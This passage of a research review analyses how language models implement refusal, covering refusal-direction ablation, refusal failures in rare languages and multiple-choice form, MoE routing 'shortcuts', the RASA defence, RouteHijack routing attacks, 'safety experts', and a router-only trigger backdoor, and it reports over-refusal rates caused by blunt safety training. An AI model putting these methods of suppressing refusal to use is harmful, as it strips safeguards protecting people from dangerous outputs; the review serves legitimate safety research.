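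GPT-OSS-20B may still have a single refusal direction. All three candidates were differences between averages, and a more thorough search might find a better one. Because GPT-OSS-20B is both a reasoning model and a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the comparison also can't separate the effect of long reasoning from that of the experts, which may carry their own refusal signals.

Even for models with a narrow signal, the result depends on the intervention. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3 in a more local way, the refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. Of 100 harmful requests, 33 changed from answered to refused and 17 from refused to answered, whereas removing random directions changed none. The direction evidently affects the decision, but removing it does not always make the model comply.

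*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which studies models that use software tools, found similar differences between models. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful text requests in Command-R and, to a lesser extent, in Mistral and Llama, but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. In every model, a weak refusal signal still helped predict an unsafe tool call. A randomly chosen unsafe call had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one between 76% and 86% of the time. The paper calls the direction a "partial mediator", which seems fair for these models.

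The evidence that refusal depends on a small part of the network is therefore strongest for OLMo-3-7B and the older chat models in the 2024 study. It is also good for Qwen2.5-7B, although other Qwen experiments have had different results. The evidence for Llama 3 models is mixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, refusal looks distributed across the network, based on one set of experiments. Most of these models are small and dense, so it is hard to say which pattern is typical of the much larger mixture-of-experts (MoE) models that companies release today.

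### Different directions with similar effects

A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, because it is incomplete, because the model can't do what the user wants, or because the request treats the model as a human being. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 such categories. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, though some were close to perpendicular. Safety refusals clustered together, apart from refusals over missing information or ability.

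This conflicts with the single-direction account less than it first seems to. When Joad and colleagues strengthened the signal along any one of the directions, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with a similar trade-off between the two whichever direction they used. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information.

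A little geometry helps to reconcile the two findings. Suppose $n$ directions all have the same cosine similarity $c$ with one another. The similarity of each direction with their average is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

With 11 directions and $c = 0.5$, this is about 0.74, so directions that are 60 degrees apart can share a large common component. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they broke the activations into smaller features. A core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, and others were specific to a topic or style.

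Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly. The extra directions offer less protection against attempts to make a model answer harmful requests than the paper's title might suggest, because they mostly preserve the model's ability to say that a question makes no sense.

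Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, make a stronger case against a single direction, because they looked only at harmful requests. Instead of comparing averages, they searched directly for directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

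$$\lambda_1 \mathbf{b}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathbf{b}_2 + \dots + \lambda_N \mathbf{b}_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ perpendicular directions $\mathbf{b}_i$, leaving out the zero vector. Each direction in the cone has to meet two conditions. Adding more of it must make refusal more likely, and removing it must make the model answer harmful requests while behaving normally on harmless ones. The largest cones had five dimensions.

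Perpendicular directions can still influence each other, because later layers combine them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that remain unaffected when another is removed, and found several. This is good evidence that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal.

Having several refusal mechanisms is not evidence that refusal is robust. If they were backups for one another, the model would still refuse after one was removed. But removing any direction in a cone is, by definition, enough to suppress refusal, so a model with five such mechanisms gives an attacker more places to interfere.

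The search also showed that the average difference captures more than refusal. Removing it from Gemma-2-9B lowered the model's score on a truthfulness test from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing a direction found by the search lowered it only to 56.7. So some of the side effects that researchers attribute to losing refusal may come from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

### Recognising harm without refusing

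In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that models represent the harmfulness of a request along one direction and the decision to refuse along another. The harmfulness signal is clearest at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal signal appears slightly later. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

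In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found the same split across languages. They translated 385 harmful requests and matching harmless ones into 17 other languages and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 8% of the harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Spanish, but over 70% in languages with less training data.

In all but the rarest of these languages, a probe could still separate harmful from harmless requests well, so the models still represented the harm. But the activations didn't reach far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. The usual limits of probes apply, especially because the paired requests differed only in the harmful phrases, so a probe might succeed by recognising a few words. For the rarest languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu, the probes came close to chance in the late layers,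 so the problem there seems to begin with detecting harm.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found a separation between refusal and knowledge as well. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a benchmark of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, asking each one in both open and multiple-choice form. The model often refused the open questions but almost never the multiple-choice ones. It chose the correct answer about as often for questions it usually refused in open form as for those it never refused.

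The refusal signal barely appeared in the multiple-choice version. For questions the model usually refused, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 in open form and 0.04 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the attention heads that select the answer letter, the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusal, at least in Llama. The evidence from Qwen3-8B was much weaker.

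In the gate model, a prompt in a less common language or a different format doesn't trigger the gate, though the gate is still intact, and the knowledge behind it remains available. Attackers need only input access to exploit these coverage failures, and developers can look for them with ordinary tests. But relying on a narrow signal makes the failures more serious, because the models have nothing else that reliably stops an answer when the signal is too weak.

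### Which stage of training builds the signal?

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared published versions of OLMo-2-1B after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and two later stages. The base model hardly ever refused, and removing its candidate refusal direction changed almost nothing. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful requests, and the refusal direction worked as it does in other chat models. That direction largely persisted through DPO and the later stages.

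Removing the direction reduced refusal much more after DPO than before, so preference training may still have made the model more dependent on it. But the stages also differ in their data and length, so the comparison can't show that the DPO loss is responsible.

Earlier training can also influence what DPO does. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining data. They refused about equally often after the same supervised fine-tuning, but then diverged clearly under the same DPO training. These measurements are of behaviour, so they don't show whether the internal refusal signals diverged too.

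Why should fine-tuning concentrate refusal in one direction? Labunets suggests that the reason is the monotonous way in which refusals begin. If a refusal starts with token $r$, the gradient of the loss on that token with respect to the final hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} L = \sum_k p_k \mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_r$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model currently gives to token $k$, and $\mathbf{w}_k$ is that token's output vector. Training moves the hidden state against the gradient, and so towards $\mathbf{w}_r$. If every example refusal begins with "I", every example pushes towards the same vector, whatever the request was about.

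Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is the total squared size of a set of vectors divided by their squared size along the strongest direction. It is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line. For the target tokens, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 2 if half of all refusals begin with "I" and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. The model's refusal activations had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

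To test the idea, Labunets taught the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different opening words across the refusals from 1 to 16. Labunets compared versions that had all reached a refusal rate of about 60%. With more varied openings, the refusal signal spread over more directions, and removing the main direction reduced refusal less.

If this holds for larger models, refusal is narrow partly because of the training text. Nearly all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals open with one of two stock phrases, and such uniformity should favour a single direction. Developers could vary the wording without changing the loss, so output-level training has some influence over how concentrated a model's refusal mechanism becomes, even though it sets no target for that concentration. However, Labunets tested only the removal of a single direction from a model with 1 billion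 parameters, and doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

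## Can a mixture-of-experts model pass safety training by changing its routing?

Safety training can make a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model refuse by changing what the experts do or by changing which experts the router selects. An output-level loss doesn't distinguish between the two. Liang, Wang and colleagues call the second an "alignment shortcut" in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. If training only sends harmful requests to other experts, the experts that used to produce harmful answers stay uncorrected, and a new jailbreak might route requests back to them.

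Liang and colleagues have good evidence that fine-tuning a small MoE model on refusals made its safety depend on its new routing. The claim that the training left the harmful experts uncorrected is less clear, and some of their measurements are evidence against it.

### How a loss on answers moves the router

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, derive the gradient that reaches a router. Suppose the router selects a set of experts $S$ for a token. The output of expert $j$ is $E_j(\mathbf{x})$, its weight in the mixture is $g_j$, and the layer's total output is $\mathbf{h}$. The gradient of the loss $C$ with respect to the expert's router score $s_j$ is then

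$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\;\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} C \cdot \big(E_j(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{h}\big) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training raises an expert's score if moving the layer's output towards that expert's output would lower the loss. When the training text is a refusal, experts that already push towards refusing gain weight, and experts that push towards answering lose it. If an expert's score falls far enough, the router selects another expert instead. Experts outside $S$ don't run, so the loss doesn't depend on what they would have done with the request.

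An expert that the router selects less often learns less. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding et al., 2026) shows that an expert's expected gradient equals the probability of selecting it times its average gradient when selected. If a harmful expert's share of tokens fell from 20% to 2%, and its average gradient when selected stayed the same, it would learn at a tenth of the original rate. The shortcut is therefore possible in principle, for much the same reason that the closing gate in the toy model protects the harmful path.

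But He et al. found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning also changes a model's routing considerably, so the model adapts partly by sending tokens to different experts. A change in routing after safety training is therefore not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

### Restoring the original routing

Liang and colleagues tested the shortcut mainly on OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 16 layers with 64 experts each and selects eight per token. They used three kinds of jailbreak, which disguise a harmful request with obfuscated text, nested fiction or persuasive wording. For each kind, they fine-tuned all the model's weights on refusals.

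They then recorded which experts the original model used in every layer while reading each jailbreak prompt, and made the fine-tuned model use the same experts while reading that prompt. Once the fine-tuned model began to answer, its own router selected the experts again. If the training had corrected the experts, the old routing should have made little difference. The table gives harmlessness rates for this model and for one trained with RASA, the remedy Liang and colleagues propose.

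| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated text | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Nested fiction | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

The fully fine-tuned model lost between 51% and 73% of its safety gains when run with the original routing. Mixtral-8x7B's harmlessness fell by about 40 percentage points in the same test.

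The fully fine-tuned OLMoE was still safer than the original model in all three cases. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training partly repaired the experts, but not enough. This seems right, although the remaining safety could also come from changes to attention or from the new routing during the answer, which the test left in place.

### Is the drop due to a shortcut?

The fine-tuned experts had never been used with the old routing, so forcing it on them may disrupt the model in other ways. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) describes how routers and experts become coupled during training. In *Router Prior Bias* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a model fine-tuned on programming shared only about 48% of its selected experts with the base model for a given token. Restoring the old routing in such a model would replace about half of the active experts at once.

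Experts can also do worse when the routing differs from that used in training. Lee, Kim and colleagues forced all tokens of a question or an answer through a fixed set of experts during training, then let the router choose freely in the tests. The average score after training on programming was 25%, compared with 33% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39% when they only nudged the router towards a similar set. Some of this loss probably came from the crude routing during training, not from the switch to free routing in the tests.

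If the restored routing had broken OLMoE, the model would probably have written nonsense, which a judge would be unlikely to count as harmful. So the drop in harmlessness suggests that the model could still write harmful answers and that the old routing brought them out. But the old routing could also have disrupted mainly what the model had learned most recently, including how to refuse these jailbreaks, which the experts had learned together with the new routing. A new skill in mathematics might suffer just as much from the old routing, even if the model had not learned it through a shortcut. Running the restoration test on a model fine-tuned for mathematics would help to separate the two explanations.

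RASA is a weak control for this problem because it hardly changes the routing. On jailbreak prompts, the KL divergence between the original model's distribution over experts and the trained model's was five to nine times larger after full fine-tuning than after RASA. Restoring the original routing is therefore a much smaller change for the RASA model than for the fully fine-tuned one, and the RASA model unsurprisingly stayed safe. A fairer comparison would change the routing of both models by the same amount.

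The most direct evidence against a simple routing shortcut is that, after full fine-tuning, the router still selected jailbreak-linked experts 82% to 85% as often as before. Liang and colleagues identify these as experts that the router selects more often when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the plain version of the same request. (They call them "Safety-Critical Experts", although these experts are associated with harmful answers, not refusals.) By the formula of He and colleagues, this reduction would weaken the experts' training signal by only 15% to 18%, other things being equal, so they still had plenty of opportunity to learn to refuse.

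The router itself also may not have learned to avoid them. Routing depends on the router's weights and on the residual stream it takes as input, and full fine-tuning changes both. When Lee, Kim and colleagues added a strong penalty that kept the router's weights close to their original values, the overlap with the base model's selections hardly changed (48.6%, compared with 48.2% without the penalty). Most of the rerouting in that model therefore probably came from changes elsewhere in the network. If the same is true of OLMoE, the new routing may be largely a by-product of training, and freezing the router, as the fine-tuning tool Unsloth does, wouldn't prevent it.

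### An unusually blunt form of safety training

The fully fine-tuned models were also not much like the models developers release. The next table shows how often different versions refused harmless requests on a standard over-refusal test. Training changed all weights, a random selection of experts, or the experts that RASA selects.

| Model and training jailbreak | All weights | Random experts | RASA |
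|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, obfuscated text | 72% | 34% | 12% |
| OLMoE, nested fiction | 100% | 84% | 12% |
| OLMoE, persuasion | 74% | 93% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, obfuscated text | 50% | 36% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, nested fiction | 74% | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, persuasion | 97% | 59% | 16% |

Before this training, OLMoE refused 17% of these harmless requests and Qwen 5%. After full fine-tuning on the nested-fiction jailbreak, OLMoE refused all of them, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 62% to 1%. These appear to be the same models as in the restoration test. A model that refuses almost everything is safe in a trivial sense, and it's hard to say what we can learn from its routing about a model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

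Developers normally mix ordinary requests into safety training so that a model keeps answering them. This experiment used supervised fine-tuning on refusals, not RLHF or DPO. Those methods could also make a model pass safety training by changing its routing, but the experiment can't show how much they would change it. A method that changes a model less might also change its routing less.

### Training only the suspect experts

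RASA (routing-aware safety alignment) tries to prevent the shortcut by controlling which weights can change at each stage. It trains on pairs of prompts with the same harmful intent, one a plain request that the model refuses and the other a jailbreak version that it answers. Liang and colleagues recheck the model's answers in every round and discard any pair that no longer fits this pattern. The method therefore needs a model that already refuses at least some plain requests.

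For each expert $e$, they calculate

$$\Delta_e = P(e \text{ selected} \mid \text{jailbreak that works}) - P(e \text{ selected} \mid \text{plain request that fails})$$

An expert that the router selects for 9% of tokens in the jailbreaks and 4% in the plain requests has a $\Delta_e$ of 0.05. Experts with the highest $\Delta_e$ count as jailbreak-linked.

Training then alternates between two phases for three rounds. The first phase fixes the router and trains only the jailbreak-linked experts on refusals to the jailbreak prompts, using the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. Another language model writes these refusals in varied wording so that the experts don't just memorise a stock phrase.

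In the second phase, the experts are fixed and only the router can change. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar{\mathbf{p}}^{(l)}_{\text{plain}} \,\|\, \bar{\mathbf{p}}^{(l)}_{\text{jailbreak}}\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\bar{\mathbf{p}}^{(l)}$ is the router's average distribution over experts in layer $l$ for each kind of prompt. This trains the router to treat a jailbreak like the plain request it disguises.

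The first phase is still output-level training because its loss depends only on the refusal. Unlike full fine-tuning, however, it doesn't update the router or any of the other experts. Only the second phase sets a target for the model's internals, and that target applies to averages over a batch, not to individual prompts. Other methods control routing differently or work around it. *SEAL* (2026), for example, leaves the router unchanged and strengthens shared experts, which process every token.

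### Are these the right experts?

Liang and colleagues ran two tests on OLMoE to see whether the selected experts account for RASA's effect. First, they restored only those experts in the trained model to their original weights, and harmlessness fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring an equal number of randomly chosen experts instead left harmlessness at 92%. Second, they transplanted the trained experts into the original model, which raised its harmlessness from 10% to 74%.

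The first test is less informative than it looks because RASA changes only the selected experts and the router. Restoring those experts undoes most of the training, while most of the randomly chosen experts had never changed. The test does show that the retrained router can't provide much safety without the retrained experts.

The transplant is better evidence because it shows that the new experts refuse most jailbreaks even with the original router. It also suggests that RASA's safety depends more on routing than the restoration test implied. The RASA model gave safe answers at least 94% of the time when the old routing was restored only for the prompt, but 74% of the time when the original router was used throughout.

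Neither test shows that these experts were the right ones to train. When Liang and colleagues applied the same procedure to randomly selected experts in OLMoE, the model also refused every request disguised by the jailbreak used in training. They take this as further evidence for the shortcut and attribute the random version's safety mainly to disturbed routing, but they give no routing measurements for that version. A simpler explanation is that training many different sets of weights can teach the model to refuse. RASA's selection causes clearly less over-refusal, as the table shows, so the choice of experts seems to matter more for keeping the model useful than for making it refuse.

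It is also unclear which experts RASA trains. The paper describes them as 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer. But it also reports that 234 to 265 experts were selected during OLMoE's training, and that 86% to 96% of them were in the first four layers. Those layers contain only 256 experts, so by this account RASA trained at least three quarters of the experts there and none of those in the last ten layers. When Liang and colleagues averaged $\Delta_e$ over all batches instead, the highest-ranking experts were spread almost evenly across the network.

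The location of the selected experts matters for the claim that different jailbreaks depend on the same experts. For any two jailbreaks, the experts in both selections made up 31% to 38% of all the experts in either, compared with about 7% for two random selections of 128 experts from the whole network. But if the selections came from the first four layers, which contain 256 experts, two random selections of 128 would share 64 on average and contain 192 between them, an overlap of 33%. Liang and colleagues don't make clear whether the jailbreak selections they compared were limited to those layers, so the overlap may mostly reflect that the selections came from early layers.

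Liang and colleagues got a more encouraging result from an independent check, in which they ranked experts with integrated gradients, a slower method that estimates how much each component contributes to an output. Its top 128 experts overlapped with RASA's by 58% to 66%, well above either chance figure, and training them gave almost the same harmlessness as training RASA's.

### How well does RASA hold up?

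RASA works very well against the jailbreaks it trains on. After training on all three kinds, OLMoE gave safe answers to 98% to 100% of jailbreak prompts and Qwen to all of them, even though the harmful requests in those prompts were not in the training data. A second, slightly stricter judge model rated 93% to 96% of OLMoE's answers safe. The models mostly kept their general abilities, but both now refused 24% of the harmless requests in the over-refusal test, a substantial increase for Qwen, which had refused 5% before training.

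Protection often didn't carry over to other jailbreaks. After training only on persuasion, Qwen gave safe answers to every persuasion prompt but to none with obfuscated text, compared with 4% for the original model. "Repair" is a little too strong a word for this, because the experts seem to have learned to refuse certain kinds of jailbreak. Like other training on examples, RASA can still miss attacks that its examples don't cover.

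The best test of the shortcut is probably an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about RASA and tries to get around the trained experts. On OLMoE, this attack succeeded 85% of the time against the original model, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% with RASA. The 60% is surprisingly high for a model that had learned to refuse so much. The attacker needed the weights to construct the prompts, but the attack used only text, so it didn't force the model into routing that no prompt would produce. However, Liang and colleagues tried only one attack of this kind, on one small model, and a different attack might do better against RASA.

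Results are weaker when the harmful request emerges over several turns of conversation. On a fixed set of such conversations written by people, training with RASA on successful cases raised harmlessness from 18% to 68% for OLMoE and from 6% to 76% for Qwen. In a harder test, several cooperating AI agents adapted their approach to the model's replies. The original OLMoE never answered safely, the version trained with ordinary RASA answered safely 20% of the time, and a version trained on whole conversations did so 45% to 55% of the time. Liang and colleagues don't know whether the remaining failures occur because the model routes around the trained experts or because those experts weren't trained enough.

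They also haven't tested RASA on very large models. The largest was Mixtral, which is far smaller than the leading open-weight MoE models.

### What can the router do alone?

A model can pass safety training by changing its routing only if routing changes alone can alter its behaviour. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (ICML 2026) shows that they can in OLMoE. It froze all the experts and trained only the router to produce a certain behaviour whenever a trigger appeared in the input. The model produced the behaviour in about 99.8% of cases and remained accurate on inputs without the trigger.

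The researchers then blocked the expert in each layer that the router favoured most on inputs with the trigger. This reduced the behaviour to an average of about 23% of cases over eight training runs, while blocking comparable experts had little effect. Most of the reduction came from blocking a single expert in layer 2. Even without this training, the router favoured that expert when the trigger was present, but the expert only affected the answer in this way after training.

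The experiment shows that an output-level loss can produce a new behaviour through routing alone, and tests on ordinary inputs wouldn't reveal it. But the experts were frozen, so training could only change the routing. In ordinary safety training the experts can change too, and the experiment doesn't show whether new behaviour would then come from changes to the routing or to the experts. Producing a fixed response to a trigger may also be much easier than recognising harmful requests in many disguises.

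Yoon and colleagues found a smaller effect on mathematics. They changed only the router in the last layer, less than 0.001% of all parameters, in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. Their loss has the same form as DPO's, but compares two selections of experts for the same token instead of two answers. It favours the selection that makes the next word of a correct solution more probable. Both models became slightly better at competition problems, so they evidently already had better routes available that ordinary training had not found.

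For refusals, however, the evidence suggests that changing the routing is not enough. When Liang and colleagues left out RASA's first phase and trained only the router, OLMoE gave safe answers to 18% of prompts with obfuscated text and 8% of those with nested fiction, both below the original model's rates. Making a jailbreak follow the average routing of a refused request did not reliably make the model refuse it. But this router was trained to imitate routing patterns, not directly on refusals. A more direct test would be to train OLMoE's router on example refusals with all other weights frozen. If the model still answered most jailbreaks, the safety that full fine-tuning achieves could not come from the router's weights alone.

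## Are there safety experts, and can they be bypassed?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that MoE models depend on a small set of "safety experts" to refuse harmful requests. If so, anyone who keeps the router from selecting those experts could bypass the model's safety training. Good evidence shows that disabling certain experts weakens refusal in some open models. It is much less clear that refusal depends mainly on a few specialised experts, or that routing determines whether a model refuses.

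Researchers disagree partly because they use "safety expert" to mean different things, and their methods can identify different experts. Most have looked for experts that the router selects more often for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Others compare refusals with harmful answers to the same request, or look for experts whose removal reduces refusal.

### The case for safety experts

In *SAFEx* (2025), disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced the model's refusal rate by 22%. Most refusals remained, but the effect is large for 0.2% of the experts. *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues) describes "unsafe routes", selections of experts that turn a safe answer into a harmful one, and concludes that the safety of MoE models is as sparse as their architecture. *MESA* (ICML 2026) reports that routing is more rigid and uneven for safety-related text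 than for general text, and calls for a shift from aligning content to aligning the model's structure.

*RouteHijack* applies this argument to RLHF and DPO, which it says mainly shape the distribution of answers given what a prompt means. But input text can change an MoE model's routing without changing what the prompt means. The paper predicts that the problem will get worse as models grow and their experts become more specialised. Across seven open MoE models, text inputs alone raised the average attack success rate from 7.1% to 69.3%.

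This result is serious because the attacker needs only input access during the attack, although preparing it requires the weights of the same model or a closely related one. Since the attack consists of text, it counts as a coverage failure, which more varied training might reduce. *RouteHijack* argues that more refusal data or adversarial training may not fully solve the problem, because such training doesn't alter the routing. But fine-tuning on refusals did change OLMoE's routing, and restoring the old routing undid much of the safety gained. *RouteHijack* also attributes the high routing probabilities of safety experts to training such as RLHF and DPO. The benefit of further training on outputs therefore remains uncertain.

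The attack also didn't rely on routing alone. When it targeted only routing, its average success rate was 29.1%, about two thirds less of an increase than the full attack achieved. The full version also exploited the way a model's safety depends on the first words of its answer. An older attack that targets only the words of the answer reached about 22% on the same models. The increases from these two partial attacks add up to about 37 percentage points, compared with 62 for the full attack, so the two weaknesses may reinforce each other.

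In Hunyuan-A13B, one of the seven models, the attack succeeded 72% of the time even though the router gave the safety experts slightly more weight than usual just before the answer began. The model used those experts less later on, but this is weak evidence that the drop caused it to comply. *RouteHijack* defines safety experts as the ones a model uses more in refusals than in harmful answers, so a model will tend to use them less whenever it complies, whatever the cause.

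### Does routing follow refusal or topic?

In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much routing changes when a model complies instead of refusing. They ran the same harmful request through a model twice, followed once by a refusal and once by a compliant answer. For each layer, they found the eight experts with the most routing weight over the answer in each run and counted how many appeared in both. For comparison, they did the same with refusals of two different requests.

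| Shared experts, out of 8 | Same request, refused and answered | Different requests, both refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 |

Changing the request affected the routing more than changing the answer from a refusal to compliance did, though only slightly more in Qwen3 by this measure.

A second test used harmless programming and translation requests, with and without added text that makes the model refuse. Adding this text left about seven of the eight main experts unchanged for programming and nearly all eight for translation. Refused programming requests and refused translation requests shared only about three.

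The third test was meant to change only the intent of a request, for example from destroying a family's happiness to creating it. The routing distributions for these matched requests had a divergence of 0.10, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 for random pairs. Intent mattered less than topic, but the divergence was still more than 40% of that for random pairs. The test used only a handful of handwritten pairs, and some also changed the topic slightly.

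Zhang and colleagues conclude that the router selects experts mainly by topic, and that refusal happens largely inside the experts that already handle that topic. This is good evidence against the idea that the router sends harmful requests to a separate group of refusing experts. In the gate model, the gate may often be inside the experts.

A small number of safety experts could still exist, because these measurements describe the routing as a whole. In Qwen3, an average overlap of 7.18 of the eight main experts means 0.82 changed per layer, or about 39 across the model's 48 layers. *SAFEx* needed to disable only 12. *RouteHijack* also compared refusals with harmful answers to the same request, but looked for the experts whose use differed most. Routing can be nearly the same on average and still differ a lot for a few experts, so both papers' measurements could be right. But in GPT-OSS-20B,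 the same calculation gives only about two changed experts in the whole network.

In the first test, Qwen3's routing diverged far more between two refusals of different requests (0.35) than between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request (0.01). This is puzzling because refusals usually share much of their wording, while a refusal and a compliant answer don't, so the two refusals might be expected to have the more similar routing. Replication by other researchers would be useful.

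### Where is the refusal signal?

Marbut and colleagues looked for the refusal signal in the outputs of individual experts in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE-1B-7B. They first computed a refusal direction from the output of a whole layer, as other researchers had done for dense models. Subtracting it made the three models answer between 66% and 94% of harmful requests, so the method also works in MoE models, even though the experts they select change.

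They then computed a separate direction from each expert's output. When they could choose any layer and text position, a single expert's direction achieved on average 78% of the whole-layer direction's attack success rate. At the location where the whole-layer direction worked best, a single expert achieved 54%, and all of the layer's selected experts together achieved 61%. The rest of the signal there probably comes from attention and earlier layers, whose contributions reach the residual stream without passing through these experts.

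The 78% result shows that one expert's output can contain a usable copy of much of the refusal signal, but it doesn't show that the model would stop refusing without that expert. To estimate the directions, Marbut and colleagues made every expert process every token, including tokens the router would never have sent to it, and they could amplify the direction before subtracting it. An expert might also merely pass on a refusal signal that it received from the residual stream.

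The experts' share of the effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Expert directions at the fixed location achieved on average 76% of the whole-layer effect without a system prompt, but only 46% with one that told the model to be safe. Marbut and colleagues suggest that refusal learned in training comes from the experts, while refusal requested by the instructions comes from attention. This is plausible, but they did not measure attention's contribution separately.

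Routing statistics did not reliably identify the experts with the most useful directions. Marbut and colleagues compared directions from the experts whose selection frequency differed most between harmful and harmless requests with directions from randomly chosen experts. The first group's directions were significantly more effective only in GPT-OSS-20B. In Mixtral with a short safety instruction, their attack success rate averaged 4%, compared with 21% for directions from random experts.

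Even in GPT-OSS-20B, the apparent concentration in a few safety experts is partly due to the counting method. The statistics included only the top-ranked expert for each token, but the model uses four and weights the first only about 1.1 times as much as the fourth. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four, the concentration largely disappeared.

Other work also suggests that refusal is spread more widely. *GateBreaker* (2025), which mainly presents an attack on the safety of MoE models, concludes from a case study that a dedicated safety expert may not exist and that safety is a distributed function. *SEAL* examined four models with shared experts, which process every token, and found that neurons linked to safety were 63% to 89% as dense in those experts as in the others. Shared experts are common in recent open models, including the DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 families, and changing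 the routing cannot bypass them.

### Frequent selection is not the same as influence

An expert can process many harmful requests without affecting whether the model refuses them, and an expert that the router rarely selects can affect refusals a lot. Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026) tested this in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* by disabling two groups of experts in each of five MoE models. They chose the first group by how much more often the router selected an expert for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. They chose the second by sensitivity, which is how much more a small change to an expert's router weights affects the model's predictions on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The two groups had equal numbers of experts in each layer, and each group made up between 1% and 4% of the model's experts. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

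| Model | No experts disabled | Chosen by frequency | Chosen by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58 | 56 | 56 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94 | 92 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 82 | 78 | 59 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 34 | 44 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94 | 93 | 74 |

How often a model used an expert for harmful prompts was a poor guide to that expert's effect on refusals. Disabling the experts that OLMoE used disproportionately for harmful prompts even made it refuse more often. Disabling the sensitive experts had a larger effect in four of the five models, and OLMoE lost about three quarters of its refusals. The other models kept most of theirs, so this experiment doesn't show that safety as a whole depends on a few experts. OLMoE refused only 34 of the requests before any experts were disabled, so it is a weak example of a safety-trained model.

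These results help explain why Marbut and colleagues found so little use for routing statistics. The statistics may also depend on whether researchers record them while the model reads a request or while it writes an answer. In *RouteHijack*, the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time when it targeted experts identified from answers, but only 30.5% when it targeted experts identified from prompts. Marbut and colleagues used prompts. They point out that *SAFEx* distinguishes experts that detect harm from experts that produce the refusal, and suspect that they mostly identified the first kind.

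This can't be the whole explanation, because Siddiky and colleagues also used prompts and still found influential experts. Their measure tracks how well the model predicts the text of the prompt, so it isn't specific to refusal and may partly pick out experts that matter for understanding harmful requests in general. Siddiky and colleagues found no incoherent answers from the models with experts disabled, but did not test whether other abilities suffered.

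### The choice of model and judge

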